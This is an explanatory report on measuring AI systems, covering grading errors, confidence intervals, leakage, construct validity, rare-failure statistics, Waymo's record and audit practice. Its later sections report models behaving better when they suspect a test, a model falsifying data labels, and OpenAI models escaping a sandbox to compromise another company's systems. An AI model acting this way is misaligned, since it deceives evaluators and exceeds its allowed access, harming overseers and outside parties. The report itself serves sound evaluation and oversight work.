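The grader is often a second language model, known as a model judge, which receives the question, the answer and the rubric and returns a grade. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking the judge's grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

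A judge's mistakes can bias the score. Suppose a judge accepts 98% of the answers that staff consider good, but also 40% of those they consider bad. If p is the true share of good answers, the judge will accept a share of 0.98p + 0.40(1 − p) overall. A reported score of 92% then means that p is (0.92 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40), or about 89.7%, which is below a pass mark of 90%. Grading more answers would not remove the bias, because the judge would still accept bad answers at the same rate. The railway would need to measure the judge's error rates and correct for them, and to repeat the check for each new assistant, since the error rates may vary with writing style.

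Software tests can also be used for grading, and they too can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects, grades a model's code by running tests on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of cases. One set of tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI later explained that developers write such tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. The faulty problems made up about 16% of the benchmark, so even a perfect programmer might have scored well below 100%.

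### How much a score of 92% proves

Assume now that the labels are right, the pass mark is 90%, and the assistant scores 92% on 500 cases. Another 500 cases would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much scores vary between samples of the same size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for cases that are simply right or wrong, where p is the score and n the number of cases:

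standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error here is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or about 1.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of 92%, from about 89.6% to 94.4%. If evaluators drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The score is above the pass mark, but the lower bound of the interval is below it. The acceptance criterion therefore has to specify in advance which of the two must reach 90%. A system with a true rate of exactly 90% will pass about half the time if only the score counts, but about 4% of the time if the lower bound has to reach 90%. The stricter rule makes sense when releasing an unfit system would do much more harm than holding back a fit one.

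The stricter rule also needs more cases. At a score of 92%, the lower bound reaches 90% only with about 707 cases. Even then, a system whose true rate is 92% has only an even chance of passing, because its score is about as likely to fall below 92% as above it. About 1,500 cases would raise that chance to roughly 80%. A railway that tests only 500 cases will reject a system this good about 60% of the time.

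The formula is unreliable for small samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred cases. When a sample contains no errors, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width. The 70% sensitivity in the earlier example is based on only 50 urgent messages, and the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 56% to 81%.

An evaluator must also decide what the score should represent. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all questions of the same kind. The railway needs generalized accuracy because its passengers' future messages will differ from the 500 in the test. The uncertainty interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes random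 variation in which cases were sampled.

#### Related questions and repeated runs

The formula holds only if the cases are independent. If the 500 messages concern 100 disrupted trains, five per train, an assistant that misunderstands one disruption will probably get several of the messages about it wrong. If the correlation between results for the same train is 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, and the interval widens to roughly 88% to 96%. Miller found a larger effect in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was 3.05 times the simple one.

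Running each case several times makes the uncertainty interval too narrow if every run is counted as a separate case, because repeated answers to one question are not independent. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each under two different prompts. Treating each model's 495 runs under one prompt as separate problems made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

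Repetition removes only some of the noise. In the same experiment, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. On about 80% of the problems, a model either succeeded all five times or failed all five times, so further runs would have averaged out little noise. In a hypothetical example from Miller, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, repetition could narrow the interval by about 42%. Zhou and colleagues used a setting with little randomness, so systems with more variable answers would gain more. Two or three runs per case are enough to estimate how much a system would gain from repetition. After that, adding new cases is usually better than repeating old ones, unless new cases take a lot of work to write and check.

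Comparing two versions of a system calls for a different calculation. *evalci* (2026) notes that a gap of two points is often within the noise, even on a few thousand items. Miller recommends giving both versions the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Suppose the old assistant gets 90% of 500 cases right and the new one gets 92%, with 20 cases that only the new one gets right and 10 that only the old one does. The interval for the improvement is −1.5 to 5.5 points if the results are treated as two separate samples, and −0.1 to 4.1 if they are analysed case by case. The second interval is narrower because the two versions get mostly the same cases right and wrong, but it still includes zero.

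### How selection inflates scores

All of these intervals assume that the system had not seen the test cases before and that the evaluators did not pick the system because of its score. In practice, both assumptions often fail, and the score is then too high.

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches a system during training. The problem is old, and a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan, cited in *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026), found it in 294 machine-learning papers across 17 fields. Language models are especially exposed because developers train them on much of the public internet. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible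 to solve from the description. In its reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required and correctly recalled roughly when the software's developers had introduced it.

This is strong evidence of exposure, but it does not show how many points each model gained from it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

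The railway could accidentally cause leakage if it trained its assistant on old correspondence and drew test questions from the same files. Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, advises asking for the dates that separate training data from test data and the share of test cases that nearly duplicate training examples. Another remedy is to have someone else hold the test data. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that scores models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

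Even without leakage, a score can be too high if developers test many candidates and keep the best. Ten versions of the assistant, each with a true accuracy of 90%, will get different scores on 500 cases by chance. If their chance errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 92% on average. The railway could report that score honestly and still have a system no better than the other nine. The usual confidence interval would not reveal the problem, because it is calculated as if only one candidate had been tested.

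*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed how selective submission can inflate scores on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Identical copies of one model received different scores, so a company able to test several entries privately could gain points without improving its model by withdrawing the weaker ones. Testing different versions of a model increased the advantage.

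Sunaryono measured how often selection leads to a wrong decision. The experiments used conventional classifiers on five collections of tasks, and accepted an update whenever the best candidate beat the current model on the validation data. On fresh data, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates, depending on the collection, performed the same as or worse than the old model. A small gain by the best of many candidates is therefore weak evidence of improvement, since this share was 38% to 64% among updates that had gained half a point or less, compared with at most 4% among those that had gained more than two points.

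Reusing a test set has a similar effect over a longer period. Each time developers see a score, adjust the system and test again, they keep the changes that suit those particular cases, even if they make every adjustment honestly. The simplest protection is to develop on one set and keep another for the final decision. If the system fails the final test and the developers use the results to repair it, they need new cases for the next attempt.

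### Whether the score measures the intended quality

A precise score from new test cases can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. "Helpfulness" and "safety" in a language model are also impossible to observe directly.

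In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well language model benchmarks measure what they claim to measure. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024, used keywords and a language model to narrow them to 522, and had 29 experts select and review 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The reviewers answered questions about how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

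Almost every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% used only data that happened to be available. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended quality.

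The choice of data matters. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define the quality they want to measure, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose representative cases and disclose the limits of any reused data. They should also prepare for leakage, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors and explain why the task is a valid measure. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, follows some of this advice. Its creators defined the task clearly, wrote new problems and had people check them. But they did not analyse errors, the problems also require reading comprehension, and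 models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because of leakage. GSM8K is a reasonable measure of school mathematics but a weaker measure of general reasoning.

The review left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and most papers had one main reviewer. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

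In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings, after dropping eight benchmarks with technical problems or too little difference between models. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, they should rank the models in a similar order. For benchmarks of bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, the rankings often had little or nothing in common. That may mean that some of the benchmarks are poor, or that a word like "bias" covers several separate qualities. Either way, a developer who replaces one such benchmark with another cannot assume that the pass mark still means the same thing.

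A benchmark's grading method sometimes affected model rankings more than its subject did. Benchmarks that used a model judge tended to produce similar rankings, even when they were meant to measure different things. This may be because judges give higher scores to a certain style of answer, or because writing free text is a distinct ability.

The clearest individual case is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other benchmarks of bias. Developers often report BBQ as the only measure of bias for recent commercial releases, so a model could score better by reasoning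 better while remaining just as biased in other situations. Other benchmarks did better, including one on over-refusal (the tendency to turn down harmless requests), which matched its label much more closely than any of the alternatives tested.

#### Benchmark passes and expert acceptance

The most direct check on a pass mark is to ask experts whether they would accept the work that passed. In early 2026, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for problems from SWE-bench Verified, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know which changes were AI-written. They also reviewed some of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed. The reasons included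 poor style, breaking other code and failing to solve the problem.

The experiment shows that a 60% pass rate on the benchmark's tests should not be read as 60% of problems solved to a maintainer's satisfaction. It does not measure what current agents can do, because the models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer could have responded to comments and tried again.

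Expert acceptance isn't a perfect standard either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests, the tests also passed on the original, slow code, so they could not have shown that the change worked. Maintainers are good judges of whether code is readable and fits the project, but evaluators also need to measure its speed.

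### What an average hides

Suppose 40 of the railway's 500 messages are transcripts of phone calls, and the assistant handles 24 of those and 436 of the other 460 correctly. Its overall score is 92%, but passengers who phone get a correct response only 60% of the time. Pandey gives a similar example, with a score of 94% overall and 61% for an important group of customers, and recommends requiring separate results for each important group before release. Hutchinson and colleagues rarely found results broken down by group in the papers they read.

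Subgroup results need more cases than a random sample usually provides. With 40 calls, the interval for that 60% runs from about 45% to 74%. The railway could collect 400 such calls and give them less weight in the overall average, so that the average still reflected the real mix of messages. It should also choose the groups beforehand. If it looked at 20 independent groups with no real difference between them, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would differ significantly from the average.

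Average scores can also hide how consistent a system is. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On one, which involved reading simple tables, the models tended to give consistent results when they answered the same question repeatedly. On the other, which involved judging logical arguments, their results varied more. A developer might fix the first kind of failure by finding the questions the system always gets wrong, and might reduce the second by running the system several times and taking the majority answer.

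### Comparing, repeating and contesting scores

Despite these difficulties, a score has advantages over an expert's general impression. Evaluators can directly compare two systems that answer the same questions under the same grading rules, and another team can repeat the measurement. Someone who disagrees with the result can point to a wrong label, an unrepresentative sample or an unjustified pass mark, and others can check the objection. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because engineers can inspect the benchmark's problems and tests one by one.

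Developers often publish too little for this to work. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the measurement was missing. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Some of those differences may come from legitimate choices of prompt or setting, but readers cannot tell which ones do when the settings are missing.

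Openness also conflicts with preventing leakage. If the railway publishes its 500 messages and labels, passengers' groups can challenge them, but future models may train on them. If it keeps them secret, outsiders have to trust the labels. The railway could publish a sample of the cases with the full grading rules, and let an independent body hold the rest.

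## What theory says about failures too rare to appear in testing

Suppose the railway tests its assistant on 3,000 realistic refund requests and finds no mistakes. The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when there are no errors, but another calculation works and shows that a perfect record guarantees less than most people would expect.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails on a share p of requests, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

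(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The railway's 3,000 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures in a day with a million requests. The forty refund requests in the earlier example are compatible with a rate as high as about 7%. The railway would need about three million clean trials to show that its failure rate is below 1 in a million.

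The limit is an upper bound, so the true rate may be much lower or even zero. But 3,000 trials can easily miss rare faults. A system that fails once in 10,000 requests has about a 74% chance of passing all of them, and would then fail around 100 times a day at that volume. If one trial fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the railway would need some 4,700 trials to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000.

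### Why testing cannot reach extreme reliability

Civil aircraft regulators ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft met this standard, it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to reveal very rare failures. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

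Developers could try to shorten testing by recording how reliability improves as they remove bugs, then extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. In one of them, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause failures most often appear first, so each remaining bug takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need a new run of failure-free trials after each repair.

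Another shortcut is redundancy, where three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of the three versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. In practice, programmers make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

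Testing cannot justify the assumption of independence either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. As Butler and Finelli point out, testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a shared failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. The railway would face the same problem if it had a second language model approve each refund. Multiplying the two models' error rates makes sense only if their mistakes are independent.

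The argument is weaker for systems that testers can run much faster than real life. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day but each input takes only a tenth of a second to test, the testing time falls from a million years to 16 months. A chatbot handles most requests separately, so a developer can run millions of them in parallel. The developer then has difficulty finding enough realistic cases and checking the answers. A model judge that wrongly rejects one good answer in 1,000 would raise about 3,000 false alarms in three million trials, and staff would have to review each one.

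Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software being extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance under which engineers could not assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection has to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

### What prior evidence can add

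These calculations use only the test results. Engineers often have other reasons to trust a system, such as a simple design, a mathematical proof or a good record with similar products. Bayesian statistics combines this prior belief with the test results.

A Bayesian analysis that starts with almost no prior belief is about as discouraging as the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini show that a system that has run for some period without failure has an even chance of running for the same period again without failure. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of only a thousand more, far fewer than a million.

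A strong prior can reduce the number of trials dramatically. Suppose the railway's engineers are 90% sure that the payment code never pays out on an invalid ticket. They also believe that if the code does have a fault, it will affect 1 in 1,000 requests. After n clean trials, the probability of a fault is

0.1 × e^(−n/1000) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−n/1000))

About 750 failure-free trials reduce this to 5%. Without the prior, the engineers would need three million such trials to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in a million.

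Most of that saving comes from the second belief. If a fault would affect only 1 request in 100,000, reaching the same confidence takes about 75,000 trials, and after 750 the probability of a fault is still almost 10%. The engineers have in effect assumed that the code is either perfect or bad enough for them to notice. That assumption may be reasonable for a short payment program, where one wrong rule usually affects a whole class of tickets, but it is hard to defend for a language model, which may fail only on an unusual combination of words.

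Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure but is tested for only 1,000 hours. One observer who accepts the system after a clean test must have already believed it had a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test raised that figure by only about four percentage points.

A good track record also provides only limited assurance. If ten earlier products all met the requirement, and the assessor knows nothing else, the next one has an 11/12 (about 92%) chance of meeting it. When the requirement is extreme, the developers are unlikely to know whether the first ten met it.

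A small doubt about a system's failure rate can account for most of the expected rate. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the rate is 1 in a million, but thinks it might otherwise be 1 in 1,000. The expected rate is then about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the 1% of doubt. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that such doubt is unavoidable and that expert judgement will remain important in claims about reliability. An expert therefore needs to say how high the failure rate could be if the main claim is wrong.

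A simple safeguard can make a modest prior more useful. Suppose the assistant proposes an invalid refund once in 10,000 requests, and engineers are 99% sure that a short checking program blocks every one. Even if a faulty checker let all of them through, the expected rate of bad payments would be 1% of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in a million. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes this strategy, in which a system's architecture gives the assessor a simple formula. But the result is an average over the engineers' uncertainty, so if the checker is faulty, the railway could make a bad payment once in every 10,000 requests.

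### Driving miles and the Waymo record

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of this problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimated how far such cars would have to drive to show they were safe. Google's test fleet of 55 cars had then driven about 1.3 million miles. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| Claim to demonstrate with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
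|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row is the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving before release.

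*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that estimates of this kind used the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million mile figure, which comes from a different formula. It also makes little difference to the 11 billion mile figure, because a fleet would have about 100 fatal failures over that distance, enough for the approximation to work well.

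Google's project later became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower, with roughly 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Differences this large take far fewer miles to detect than the 20% improvement in the 2016 calculation. But Waymo still does not have enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone, so that part of the estimate has held up. The cars drove these miles among the public after release. Waymo uses other methods to decide whether new software is ready, and uses the crash figures as a check afterwards.

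Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and anyone can download the data. The analysis adjusts for where in each city the cars drive and for injury crashes that people do not report to the police. So the evidence for fewer injuries on city streets is strong.

Despite that record, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on November 5, 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway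 operations of its self-driving cars*).

Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier pause and corrective action, and Waymo had gradually resumed the rides from late July. The state regulator said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite the changes. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo's overall crash rate can be good despite the unfixed fault for three reasons. The comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles. It also counts only crashes, so a car that enters a closure and hits nothing doesn't affect the rate. Even if freeways were included, failures in a rare situation would barely change the average. Suppose a car meets a closure once every 100,000 miles, wrongly enters one in ten, and injures someone in one of every 50 it enters. That would add only 0.02 injury crashes per million miles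 to a rate of 0.67, even though the car handles closures badly.

To show that a repair works, Waymo would have to count encounters with closures instead of miles driven. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a failure would support a claim that the cars enter fewer than 1 closure in 1,000. Those encounters would also have to be varied, because three cars running the same software at the same closure are closer to one trial than to three.

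MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that another difficulty was Waymo's changing software and vehicles, which mean that many of the miles were driven by earlier versions. Waymo acknowledges that it mostly pools miles from different releases, because dividing them would leave too few for each. The pooled figure is good evidence about the service over several years, but weaker evidence about the latest update.

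### Forecasting failures from near misses

A pass or fail result doesn't show how likely a failure was. An assistant may answer two questions correctly even though it had a 1 in 100 chance of giving a harmful answer on the first and a 1 in a billion chance on the second. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that n samples almost always contain no failures when a failure's probability is far below 1/n. Those samples therefore cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

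*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts rare failures from test questions that come close to causing them. For each question, it estimates the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the question will produce the unwanted behaviour. It then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to questions more dangerous than any in the test.

The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For the highest scores, the method assumes a straight-line relationship:

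ln(share of questions scoring above s) ≈ a − b × s

The developer estimates a and b from the riskiest test questions and extends the line. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test questions have an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and 10 have one above 1 in 1,000. A line through these two points predicts that about one question in 660,000 will have a probability above 1 in 10. The test would almost certainly contain no such question, but a service with a million requests a day would receive one or two daily.

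To check the method, the researchers forecast how often questions would exceed thresholds that no test question had reached, then compared the forecasts with results at a larger scale. For specific harmful outputs, they measured the probability of informative keywords, because any complete answer was very unlikely. The forecasts worked well in every setting they tried. A simpler method, which assumed the probabilities were log-normally distributed, did much worse. It moderately underestimated how dangerous the worst questions would be, and so severely underestimated how common they were.

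Small samples make such forecasts uncertain. In the example above, if 12 questions instead of 10 had exceeded 1 in 1,000, the prediction would rise from one question in 660,000 to about one in 270,000. A developer could still use the forecast to decide where to look for problems, but it is not a precise failure rate. The forecast also applies only if future questions resemble the test questions. Someone searching for a harmful answer may find a dangerous question much sooner.

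### When clean trials mislead

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Testers often produce many cases by filling in templates, which can break this assumption. If the railway's 3,000 requests come from 100 templates, and the assistant always handles requests from the same template the same way, there are only 100 independent trials. The upper limit is then 3% instead of 0.1%.

The trials must also come from the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers cannot test a program in one environment and use the results to predict its reliability in another. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind that the test never included, such as messages in Welsh. The assistant might fail on all of them, so the upper limit on its overall failure rate is about 1.1%. More tests of the familiar kind could reduce only the 0.1% that comes from the other requests.

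Finally, the system must behave the same way in testing as in use. Ordinary software usually does if the conditions match, but advanced language models are less dependable. Developers and outside evaluators have found that these models can often distinguish a test from real use, and some write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour, but the possibility makes a test record without failures harder to interpret.

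If the assistant recognised 90% of the 3,000 requests as tests and behaved better than usual in those, only the other 300 would provide evidence about ordinary use, and they would support an upper limit of 1% rather than the apparent 0.1%. The railway would not know which 300 they were, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Replaying real passengers' messages would make the tests more convincing, but the assistant might still notice that the ticket database held only a few dozen customers or that no payment ever reached a bank.

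## Audits: how they work and what they have found

Anyone who relies on the railway's 3,000 clean trials has to trust that staff ran all of them, counted every failure and kept the requests out of the assistant's training data. An auditor can check this by reading the logs, rerunning some of the trials and talking to the people who ran them. The reliability of the auditor's conclusion depends on what the company let the auditor see and whether the auditor was free to report bad news.

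### From scope to response

The auditors and the railway first agree on a scope. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the version of the system, its permitted uses, the tools connected to it and anything the auditors left out. A finding applies only within those limits. If the auditors examined the assistant in English, their conclusion doesn't cover a Welsh version that the railway adds later.

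The auditor next needs criteria, which may come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own promises. A rule such as "no refunds on invalid tickets" is easy to audit, but "responsible use of AI" is hard to audit until someone lists what it involves. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues list good practice for each stage from the first proposal to monitoring in use, and provide interview questions for managers, developers, users and the people affected. They tried this method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. Because they ran both trials themselves, the results show that the method is workable but do not yet show that other auditors would reach the same findings.

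The auditors then negotiate access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for auditing frontier developers, recommends that auditors count it against a company if it refuses to show them something and gives no good reason. Financial auditors already work this way.

Once auditors have access, they gather evidence, usually from a sample. Suppose the railway updated its assistant 50 times last year and skipped the refund test before five of the updates. An auditor who checks the records of 20 updates chosen at random has about a 93% chance of finding at least one of the five. But that figure assumes the railway handed over a complete list and let the auditor choose from it. If the railway picked the 20 itself, even a careful auditor might find none of the five.

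An audit's conclusion should state its scope, how confident the auditors are, what they could not examine, and which later changes would mean it no longer applies. Companies usually see a draft first, and their edits can matter even when the conclusion stays the same. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to test its gpt-oss models. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison with an unpublished draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR removed the comparison without changing its conclusions, but the comparison had been part of its account of how OpenAI followed up on a recommendation.

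In the last step, the audited company decides how to respond, unless a law or contract requires a particular response. In the gpt-oss case, OpenAI published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, with reasons, so readers could check its response against the findings.

### Who audits, and what they audit

Internal auditors work for the company but not for the team that built the system. They can see almost everything, but their employer may not welcome an unfavourable report. External auditors have less to fear from the company but often lack data they need. Kim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. At present, developers rely mostly on their own staff. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and found that 68% were internal. Most of these were scored tests rather than audits. The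 Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's safety claims, add independence and bring in missing expertise.

Audits also differ in what they examine. A model audit would examine the language model the railway bought from a supplier. An application audit would examine the assistant, including the payment code and the instructions to the model. An organisation audit would examine how the railway decides on releases, who reads complaints and whether anyone has the authority to switch the assistant off.

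Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors of frontier developers should judge the organisation as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can be misleading. They give four ways this can happen. The auditors may look at the company's best-known product while staff use a riskier internal model. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. The public product may be secure while the servers that store the model are not.

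Kalkar and colleagues would instead attach a finding to a particular use, because the same model may draft emails in one company and screen job applicants in another, and perhaps only the second use needs an independent check. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because the railway can't learn from an audit of its supplier whether its own refund rules are right, and an audit of the railway can't show whether the supplier tested its model honestly. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

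Organisation audits show most clearly what tests and scores leave out. Auditors can find out whether a developer published only the best three of ten evaluations, whether it followed its own release rules, and whether a warning reached anyone who could act on it.

### Outputs, internals, and records and staff

Black-box access, the narrowest form, lets auditors send inputs to a model and read its outputs. It is cheap and enough to find many faults, but it is less informative when a model does well. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that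 the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's behaviour in either direction.

White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its learned numbers and the network's activity as it runs. Auditors can examine these for signs that the model has detected a test, or retrain the model to see what it could do without its safeguards. Grey-box access gives auditors more than black-box access but not the full model. They might get the probability of each possible next word, or a version with the safeguards switched off.

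Access to a model cannot replace access to a company's records and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that the risk from an agent working inside a company depends on its tasks, its permissions and whether anyone is watching it. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models broke out of their restricted environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version before release could not have caught this, because the incident happened much earlier in development.

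Charnock and colleagues therefore favour embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work in the developer's offices with access like that of its employees. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work on site. METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic and found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring of internal agents. Model scores would not have revealed these weaknesses, because they lay in the company's own systems. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.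 Embedded evaluators therefore also need enough time and access to the main evidence.

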